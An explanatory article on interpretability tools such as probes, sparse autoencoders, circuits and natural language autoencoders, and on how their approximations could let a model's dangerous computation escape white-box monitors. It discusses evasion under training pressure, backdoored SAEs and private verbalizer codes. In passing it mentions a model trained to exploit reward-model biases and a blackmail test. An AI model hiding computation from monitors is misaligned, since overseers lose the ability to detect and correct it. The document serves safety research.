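# Approximations in interpretability tools as an attack surface

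## Monitoring tools and what they simplify

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them in many steps to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers can record all of these numbers, but nobody can understand them in raw form, so researchers build tools that reduce them to a score, a few labelled features, a diagram or a few sentences of English. All of these tools are approximations that keep some of the information in the model and drop the rest. If training or selection favours good scores on such a tool, a capable model could come to do dangerous computation in the part that the tool drops.

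Approximations in interpretability tools matter because developers want to use the tools as white-box monitors, which read a model's internal numbers and not only its text or actions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's main goals. The need has since grown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of the model's thinking goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

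### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation and usually has thousands of coordinates.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. If h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, then

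h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The running total is the residual stream. By the last layer, it contains the token's original vector plus everything that every module has added. A tool attached at layer 20 therefore receives the sum of twenty layers' work, with no record of which module added what and no information about what later layers will do with it. The equation is also slightly simplified. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives it in this form and notes that it omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

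Most of the tools also rely on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Researchers call these directions features. A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents many more features than it has coordinates, so features overlap and a single coordinate takes part in many unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues treat the first hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, such as features that need several dimensions.

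### What each tool keeps

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as deception or harmful intent. Its builder collects activations from texts with and without the property and fits one weight per coordinate. For a new activation h, the probe computes the score w·h + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A cruder method sets w to the difference between the two groups' average activations, and probes of this kind have almost perfectly identified the inputs that trigger a planted backdoor. The score reduces thousands of coordinates to one number, the activation's position along w. Two activations that differ only at right angles to w therefore get the same score, even if the difference changes what the model does. Barez and colleagues also stress that an accurate probe proves that the information is present in the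 activation, but not whether the model uses it.

A probe needs somebody to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to produce a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

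‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. Another version simply keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Labels come afterwards, when a person or another model looks at the texts on which each feature is most active. The SAE discards whatever its dictionary has no entry for, along with features that were present but too weak to make the cut. The standard version also understates the strength of the features it keeps, because the penalty applies to them too. A monitor built on an SAE then discards a second time, since it tracks only those features whose labels somebody judged relevant.

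While probes and SAEs describe a vector at one point, a circuit describes how parts of the model work together. It is a subset of the model's components said to implement a behaviour, with the other components removed or averaged out. To find one, researchers pick a narrow task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, and a measure of success, such as how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. They run the model on a sentence and on an altered version of it. Then they go through the connections between components, starting from the output, and replace the value each one carries with the value from the altered run. If this changes the measure by less than a chosen threshold, they cut the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. The procedure drops every connection whose effect was small when tested, including connections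 that matter only in combination. It also leaves out everything the model does on inputs unlike those in the task's dataset.

Low-rank projection keeps a few directions of the activation space and discards the rest. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), takes a large sample of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the top ten directions reduces each activation to ten numbers. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of how the model uses that variation.

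Attribution is an estimate of how much each input or component contributed to an output. The direct way to find out is the replacement experiment just described, but it costs a separate run of the model for every component or connection. Edge attribution patching, a widely used shortcut, needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all connections together. For each connection it multiplies the slope of the success measure by the size of the change:

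effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_original − h_altered),

where M is the measure of success and h is what the connection carries. This is a first-order estimate. It is exact if M responds to h in a straight line, and it discards curvature and any interaction between components. Circuit Tracer, a tool that draws graphs of influence between features for a single prompt, also holds the model's attention patterns fixed while it computes the links, so its graphs leave out how the model came to attend to one token over another.

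The newest family of tools turns activations into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the reconstruction matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the English description takes the place of an SAE's dictionary code. Nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or true. It stays readable because both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point.

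Such a description keeps only what a few paragraphs can convey about a single vector. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, that vector is the activation of one token at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The Anthropic version loses the activation's length because it scales every activation to length one before training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions can also include false details, such as naming a king who does not appear in the text, though the general theme tends to be right.

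### Reconstruction error and the variance trap

For any tool that rebuilds activations, it is easy to say how much went missing. The reconstruction error is the activation minus its reconstruction, h − ĥ. To judge whether an error is large, researchers compare it with how much the activations vary in the first place. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

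where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a tool that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1. Some papers give the complement, the fraction of variance explained.

FVU measures the size of a reconstruction's error, which can be a poor guide to how much the error matters. Suppose the variances of an activation's coordinates add up to 100. One coordinate, with variance 1, is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, independently of the others, and its sign alone decides whether the model complies with a request or refuses. If a tool reproduces every other coordinate exactly but replaces this one with its average, 0, the squared error is 1 on every activation, so the FVU is 1/100 and the tool explains 99% of the variance. Yet anyone who tries to predict the decision from the reconstruction will be right only half the time, because the reconstruction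 contains no information about the sign. A tool that kept only the deciding coordinate and replaced the others with their averages would have an FVU of 0.99, but its reconstruction would let someone predict every decision correctly.

Trained networks show a milder form of this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, a simple one (linear in the input) and a complicated one (highly nonlinear). It made no mistakes on new data for either property, and it reported both the same way, as yes-or-no answers read from its last hidden layer. In that layer, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. A plot of the activations along their top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple property and little sign of the complicated one.

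Simple properties take up more of the variance partly because networks tend to learn them first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the complicated property first. A complicated property can also take several inequivalent internal forms, which divides its variance among them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the earlier paper behind these experiments, argues that training SAEs on squared error favours high-variance features, so an SAE may neglect others that matter to the computation.

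These were small networks on artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. The complicated property was also not well hidden, since the network's final step extracted it with a linear classifier. A probe trained on the right labels should therefore find it too. Different tools discard different information, so a probe may detect what PCA misses.

### Omission, tampering and training

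Three different things can go wrong with a monitor built on an approximation, and people often run them together.

The first is accidental omission. The tool's simplification happens to leave out something important, although nobody shaped the model with the tool in mind. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit, while the circuit is in the other 70%. A better tool helps with this coverage problem, and so does a report that states what share of the computation the team examined.

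An outsider who knows which features a monitor tracks can search for inputs that leave those features inactive. Attackers can also target the tool itself. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a published SAE can be compromised so that inserting it changes a model's behaviour, even though the language model itself is unmodified. The remedies are ordinary computer security measures, such as checking where a file came from.

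A model's own training could also shift computation to where the tool does not register it, even without an attacker or any intention by the model to hide something. Training nudges a model's weights towards whatever scores well. If the score depends on a monitor's verdict, directly or because developers keep the models that pass, it improves when the model stops the unwanted behaviour, but also when the model continues it in a form that the monitor's approximation leaves out. The second outcome is evasion. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. They present this as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

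They do recount a harmless episode that resembles evasion. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a network in which strongly active neurons suppress the others, hoping that each neuron would represent one concept. More neurons did become readable, but the network also packed many features together into the weakly active neurons, and a later normalisation step could scale these back up to usable strength. The constraint was part of the network's design, and there was no monitor or bad behaviour involved, so the episode provides little evidence about how likely evasion is. It does illustrate how a network trained under a constraint meant to make it readable can become more readable in one place while keeping unreadable material in another.

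When a tool's omission is accidental, a measurement of the tool's error stays valid as long as the model stays the same. Training that optimizes the model against the tool can change that error, so a measurement made beforehand may be worthless afterwards.

### Four premises

The worry about training depends on four premises, all of which must hold for the same model and tool. Researchers can test the first two on existing models. The last two require experiments that apply optimization pressure (any process that favours models scoring well on some measure) and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

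1. *The tools discard something systematic.* Supporting evidence would be errors with a pattern: the same kinds of feature missing from one input to the next and from one training run of the tool to another. Against it would count errors that behave like random noise, or that shrink towards nothing as tools get larger. The bias against low-variance features is a point in favour, though most of the detailed evidence for it comes from small networks.

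2. *The discarded part can carry safety-relevant computation.* The variance example proves that this is possible on paper, since a yes-or-no decision needs very little variance. For real models the natural test is to delete the discarded part and see whether refusals, lies or other behaviours of interest change. If they do, the premise gains support. If nothing changes, that counts against it, but less than one might expect: Barez and colleagues warn, about deletion experiments in general, that a model may hold the same information elsewhere and carry on.

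3. *Some pressure favours moving computation there.* It could be that giving up the behaviour is easier for a model than relocating it, or that computing in the discarded part costs too much in performance. Training runs in which the behaviour simply disappears would point that way. The premise gains support if the behaviour persists, the monitor's score drops and the relevant information turns up in the discarded part more than in a comparison model. A lower score alone proves nothing, because a model that has really improved also scores lower.

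4. *The move would go unnoticed.* A shift of computation may leave marks: a rising FVU on certain inputs, a disagreement between two tools with different blind spots, or bad behaviour plain enough to show up in ordinary testing. If such marks appear reliably, developers have a warning even when the original monitor stays silent. The premise holds only if the other checks that a developer would realistically run stay silent too.

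## What sparse dictionaries and text descriptions leave out

SAEs are a good place to start testing the first premise, that interpretability tools discard something systematic. An SAE's reconstruction error is a vector that anyone with the model and the SAE can compute for as many activations as they like. If the errors were noise, knowing the activation would not help predict them.

### Where SAE errors come from

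Written out in full, an SAE's encoder and decoder are

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + S(z),

where the penalty S depends on the SAE's design. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examine two newer designs that suffer less from the understated feature strengths of the standard version. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features, need no penalty, so S is zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a learned threshold and keeps an entry only if it exceeds that threshold. Its penalty is λ times the number of features in use.

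Both designs make some error almost unavoidable. A TopK reconstruction is a constant plus a sum of at most k directions, often around 50, while the activation has thousands of coordinates. A JumpReLU SAE is trained with a penalty of λ for each active feature. Suppose that a feature's direction has length one and is at right angles to the others in use, and that the activation extends a distance a along it. Including the feature lowers the squared error by a², so if a² is smaller than λ, the loss is lower without the feature, however much the model depends on it. Neither objective has a term for what later layers do with the activation.

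The encoder adds errors of its own, because it picks features with a single matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for a good combination of features from the same dictionary. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by only 3–5%, so a better encoder alone would not help much.

### Errors with a pattern

For their main experiments, Engels and colleagues used ready-made SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), from Google, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), from Meta. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested the predictions on the rest, reporting R², the share of variance the predictions explain.

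The size of the error was highly predictable. For most SAEs, a linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, with lower figures near the start and end of a network. Predictions based only on the current token were much worse, except in the first few layers.

The error vector itself was harder to predict, but still partly predictable. The researchers fitted a matrix B so that Bh best estimates the error h − ĥ. The estimate's R² ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE. They call Bh the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. The cosine of the angle between Bh and h was around 0.5, so B does more than correct for the reconstructions being too short, which they are by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs. If B only scaled the activation, the cosine would be close to 1. The researchers conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some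 large subspaces, or sets of directions.

Would a bigger dictionary fix this? Engels and colleagues measured how much variance remains unexplained even after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(h, ĥ + Bh).

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew wider, provided that the number of features active at once stayed the same. Wider dictionaries reduced only the linear error, and even that did not seem to be approaching zero, since the curve that best fits the total error levels off above the nonlinear error. The extrapolation to very wide dictionaries is a guess, however. The nonlinear error drops when the SAE may use more features at once, and in some other layers it also fell somewhat with width.

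Large SAEs also do poorly on the same tokens as small ones. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, multiplying a smaller SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a large SAE's error on that token quite well. A developer who replaces a small SAE with a large one therefore gets smaller errors, but on mostly the same tokens.

So the errors have a pattern, and at a fixed sparsity they do not shrink towards nothing. Both findings support the first premise. It is less clear how much of the nonlinear error is information from the model. Engels and colleagues propose that an SAE's error has three sources:

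error = missing features + dense content + distortions introduced by the SAE.

Missing features are concepts without a dictionary entry. Dense content is anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few directions. Distortions are mistakes about features the dictionary contains, such as a wrong strength. The researchers suspect that the nonlinear error is mostly distortion. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. In tests on simulated activations with known amounts of added noise, their estimate of the distortion had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. But this worked only when they built the simulated activations from a real SAE's features, and it failed for sums of random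 vectors.

If they are right, much of the error floor comes from the SAE inaccurately reproducing features already in its dictionary. A model could not store anything in that distortion, because it exists only in the SAE's output. The main concern would then be the missing features and the dense content.

### What the errors do to predictions

Researchers usually test whether an error matters by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and measuring the model's cross-entropy loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 16-million-feature SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Engels and colleagues found that adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the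 size of the error added, so both parts affect predictions.

SAE errors at first seemed especially harmful. Engels and colleagues recount that in 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the reconstructions damaged predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors.

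Follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim replaced the random direction in this comparison with the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, and the gap disappeared. A likely reason is that activations do not fill their space evenly. A random direction is almost at right angles to most of the directions that later layers use, so moving the activation along it has little effect on the model. The difference between two real activations lies along directions that the model does use. SAE errors are therefore about as harmful as any other realistic change of the same size. This weakens Gurnee's result considerably, although it also means the errors do not behave like random noise.

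A newer experiment shows that a smaller error can do more damage than a larger one. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) observe that much of a later layer's activation is carried over from earlier layers. They predict the later activation from an earlier one with a linear map and a constant, and train the later SAE only on what this prediction misses. To reconstruct the full activation, they add the prediction back to the SAE's output.

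In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, this method explained 78–86% of the variance, while ordinary SAEs explained 82–90%. Yet the new method preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level when the researchers replaced the activations at four layers and gave each SAE its input from the unmodified model. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they also tried a harder test, in which later SAEs received activations that earlier replacements had altered. The loss rose by 0.74–1.09 with the new method and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

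In Pythia, however, ordinary SAEs did better on the harder test when very few features could be active. They also usually did better at removing a misleading attribute from the model's representation without damaging useful information. Still, the variance trap is a practical problem in real language models, because a developer who picks the SAE that explains the most variance may get one that preserves less of what the model does.

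### Which concepts go missing

A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training assigns them to patterns that are common in its data. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but a 34-million-feature SAE trained on the model had features for only about 60% of them.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models, and their remaining error contained less linear structure. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the general-purpose SAE's features on medical text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". So at least some of what a general-purpose SAE discards is ordinary content that it could have learned if that content had been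 more common in its training text. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a finding more relevant to safety, that SAEs trained on chats had features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on general text did not.

They also cite a result showing that two SAEs trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features if their random starting weights differ. This is a mild point against the premise, since a concept missing from one SAE may be present in another.

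Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out mathematically which concepts even an optimal dictionary can leave in the error. The theory covers the standard objective, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths. At an optimum, no small change to those strengths can lower the loss. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for some other concept. One possible change is to let the dog feature's strength also vary slightly with the missing concept. This could improve the reconstruction, but it has a cost. Strengths cannot be negative, so on inputs where the dog feature is off, making room for the variation means raising its strength above zero, which increases the penalty. The concept can stay in the error only if the cost outweighs the gain. In symbols,

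−cos(w, u) must lie within the range of λs/σ² on inputs where the feature is off.

Here w is the direction of the dog feature and u is the direction of the missing concept. The variable s is how far the missing concept is above or below its average on a given input, and σ² is the variance of s across inputs.

The condition is easy to meet if the missing concept varies widely while the feature is off. A higher penalty λ widens the permitted range, and so does a weaker concept, because halving s divides σ² by four. The easiest concepts to leave out are therefore weak ones that vary independently of everything in the dictionary.

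A missing concept that depends on a feature, as "labrador" depends on "dog", behaves differently. Whenever the dog feature is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to a single value and the condition almost always fails. An optimal dictionary would fold the labrador direction into the dog feature, even if the two directions were at right angles. This only partly helps monitoring, because the concept is no longer in the error but still has no feature of its own, and someone who looks at the active features would see only "dog".

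Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a concept to be left out of the dictionary, and real SAEs have imperfect encoders and often use other penalties. Dorrell tested a related set of conditions, about how features may overlap, in an SAE for GPT-2 small. About 14 million pairs of features showed no violations on the kind of English web text used in training, but violations appeared on French, German and computer code. On code, the error also showed signs of structure that the dictionary could usefully have captured. An SAE that fits its training data well may thus leave out more when the model works on something else, which is a concern for a monitor that has to handle unusual inputs.

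The design of an SAE also limits which shapes of concept it can capture. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a feature in a standard or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits a concept that such a boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK SAE keeps only the strongest features, which suits concepts that point in clearly different directions. It also keeps the same number of features for every activation, although a yes-or-no property may need one dimension and a complex narrative many.

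On artificial clusters of points, standard and JumpReLU SAEs had no feature that picked out a cluster if a flat boundary could not separate it from the others. TopK SAEs had large errors on concepts with more dimensions than k. Hindupur and colleagues report similar problems in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model. They do not test a large chat model, so it is uncertain how many concepts such a model would represent in these ways. Known examples include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

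### Features that stay silent

Even when a dictionary has a feature for a concept, the feature may not activate every time the concept appears. If the texts that activate a feature most are all harmful requests, its label will be "harmful requests", but the label doesn't show how many other harmful requests don't activate it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably features activate on texts similar to those known to activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it and gave them to a language model, which wrote ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The researchers withheld any written description of the feature so that a bad label could not affect the result.

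A feature with a clear label can still fail to activate on relevant text. In an SAE with about a million features for the smaller Gemma 2 model, 1,347 of the features tested had high interpretability scores. Most of these activated on more than half of the new texts, but 82 did not, and 23 of those activated on at most a fifth. People who compared texts without knowing their origin agreed that the features had missed relevant material. They rated 79% of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature.

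Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million, and the same trend appeared in seven SAE designs. One known cause is absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", the general feature often doesn't activate on "short", because activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. Dorrell's theory predicts this, because an optimal dictionary turns a general concept and a special case of it into two categories that never occur together. General features can therefore miss more cases as a dictionary gains more specific ones.

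This complicates the case for using bigger dictionaries in monitors, because a wider SAE usually has a lower FVU, but a single feature in it may be a less reliable alarm. A monitor could combine several related features if its builder knows which ones belong together. Tian and colleagues' averages also exclude rare features and features that were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, and features for rare but dangerous behaviour could easily be among them.

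### Transcoders and error nodes

An SAE rewrites an activation at one point in the model. A transcoder is a similar dictionary that approximates a step of computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing method uses transcoders to graph how features influence each other and the model's answer on a particular prompt.

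Transcoders also make errors, which the method includes in the graph. For each layer and token, an error node holds the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. With these nodes, the values in the graph add up to what the model computed on that prompt. Including the errors is more transparent than dropping them, because a reader can check how much of the answer depends on them.

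But error nodes have only outgoing arrows. The graph shows what the error influenced, but not what it represents or which earlier features produced it. If a safety-relevant step took place in the error, the reader would see a number without an explanation. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the SAE error at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model from the SAE features of the components that feed into that layer, and could account for at most about 10% of it.

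### When the bottleneck is English text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) must describe an activation in at most about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained theirs on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which its reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, while the reconstructor learned to estimate the activations from them more accurately.

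The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance, leaving an FVU of 0.2–0.4. Ordinary SAEs explained more in the Pythia experiments, but the models and layers differ too much for a fair comparison.

Text descriptions of activations convey information that the model uses. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with the word "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description of the model's activation and changed related words too. They then reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. Adding the difference between these reconstructions to the model's own activation changed the rhyme only about half the time. Replacing the model's activation with the edited reconstruction never changed the rhyme. The researchers suggest that the reconstruction may be too imprecise,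 or that the plan may be stored partly in other layers or tokens.

NLAs can also pick up things that SAEs miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The SAE, trained on generic text, had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's descriptions included that idea, even though the NLA's training text didn't mention it either. The comparison is a little unequal, because the NLA began as a copy of the model, with its knowledge. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

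The main objection to NLAs is that reconstruction is the wrong test of a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, because even a false detail can lead the reconstructor to the right vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from a closely related method by Chalnev. Its descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

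Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Even so, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that false claims became more common in three open models as reconstruction improved, though a modified training method limited the increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over details and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. This advice comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but nobody has a comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

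Another possible failure is a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. But in some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers think enough further training would probably have the same effect on their current NLAs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the reconstructor that trained alongside the verbalizer with an independent one, which is a sensible check because a private code should be of little use to a reconstructor that never learned it.

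Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted backdoor, which may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it. They have not seen this limit their audits so far, and they are unsure how important it is. However, an NLA might do better than an SAE or a linear probe on information that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

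An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and users have to choose which tokens to examine. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response to see whether the model suspected it was being tested. They found signs of suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it in its own text. Even on tokens right next to such a remark, the NLA's descriptions did not mention the suspicion.

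## Where pruned circuits and low-rank simplifications fail

Researchers reduce a model to a circuit or low-rank projection by deleting components or dimensions. They usually choose what to keep by looking at a sample of inputs, so they may delete something that matters only on other inputs.

### How researchers choose what to delete

The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given text such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", GPT-2 small continues with "Tiffany". To test which connections matter, researchers use a version with different names, called the corrupted sentence.

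To check a finished circuit, researchers run the model with every deleted connection set to its value from the corrupted sentence. They usually score the circuit by its average disagreement with the full model:

average over (x, x̃) of D_KL(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)).

Here x is the sentence, x̃ is the corrupted sentence, M(x) is the full model's probabilities for the next token, and C(x, x̃) is the circuit's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows large when the circuit gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the full model.

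An average can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose a connection matters on one input in a thousand, and deleting it raises the divergence on that input by 5. The average divergence rises by only 0.005, so any pruning threshold above that will remove the connection.

Low-rank projection has a similar weakness. Given sample activations x₁ to xₙ, the method finds the k directions that minimise

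Σ ‖xᵢ − Pxᵢ‖²,

where P projects an activation onto the kept directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem. It works like PCA, except that it doesn't require subtracting the average activation first. If none of the sample activations extends along some direction, dropping that direction adds nothing to the sum. A new input's activation could still lie mostly along it.

### Circuits on their worst inputs

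uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured how badly three published circuits fail on their worst inputs. Besides the IOI circuit, they tested a greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third circuit comes from a small four-layer model and predicts which parameter the documentation of a Python function will describe next.

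For each task they sampled a million pairs of ordinary and corrupted inputs. In one version of the test, the pairs matched as they had when researchers first found the circuits. In the IOI task, for instance, both sentences had the same place and object and differed only in the names. The KL divergences were:

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
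| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is nearly certain of the right name, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%. At 8.83, the probability is about 1 in 7,000. The failures occurred on harmless sentences. In one, Rachel goes on an outing with Brandon and then gives a kiss to somebody. GPT-2 small correctly predicted "Brandon" as the next name, while the circuit confidently predicted "Rachel".

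In a harder version of the test, any ordinary sentence could be paired with any corrupted one. The IOI circuit's average divergence rose to 5.15 and its maximum to 14.64. The circuit wasn't designed for this test, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the test because the published explanation of the circuit gives the place and object no role in finding the right name, so changing them in the deleted part of the model should not matter.

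Some failures followed a pattern. The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, possibly because components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, and the circuit often predicted that input's "file" parameter, which did not appear in the real function. The deleted connections therefore carried enough information to override the circuit. Other failures looked random, and the researchers could not confirm a general explanation for the docstring failures.

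This supports the first premise for two of the three circuits. The greater-than circuit held up well, since its top prediction was a valid year even on its ten worst pairs. Large errors were also rare with matched inputs. Only one IOI pair in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34. A circuit with such rare errors may be good enough to explain typical behaviour, but a monitor for rare, dangerous behaviour has to work on unusual inputs like these.

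### How much a readable circuit leaves out

A circuit's size depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this for the IOI task with the score

F = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupted) ÷ (Y_model − Y_corrupted),

where Y is how much higher the right name scores than the wrong one. F is 1 if the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right name, and 0 if it does no better than a run in which every connection has its corrupted value.

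In a version of GPT-2 small with some additional ordinary training, 1,000 of the 32,491 connections were enough for 87% faithfulness. Reaching 90% took 4,000 connections, and reaching 95% took 16,000, about half the total. A circuit small enough to study may thus leave out many connections that each contribute little but matter together. These counts are upper limits on the number of connections needed, because Elimadi ranked the connections with a gradient shortcut and tested only certain circuit sizes, each about double the last.

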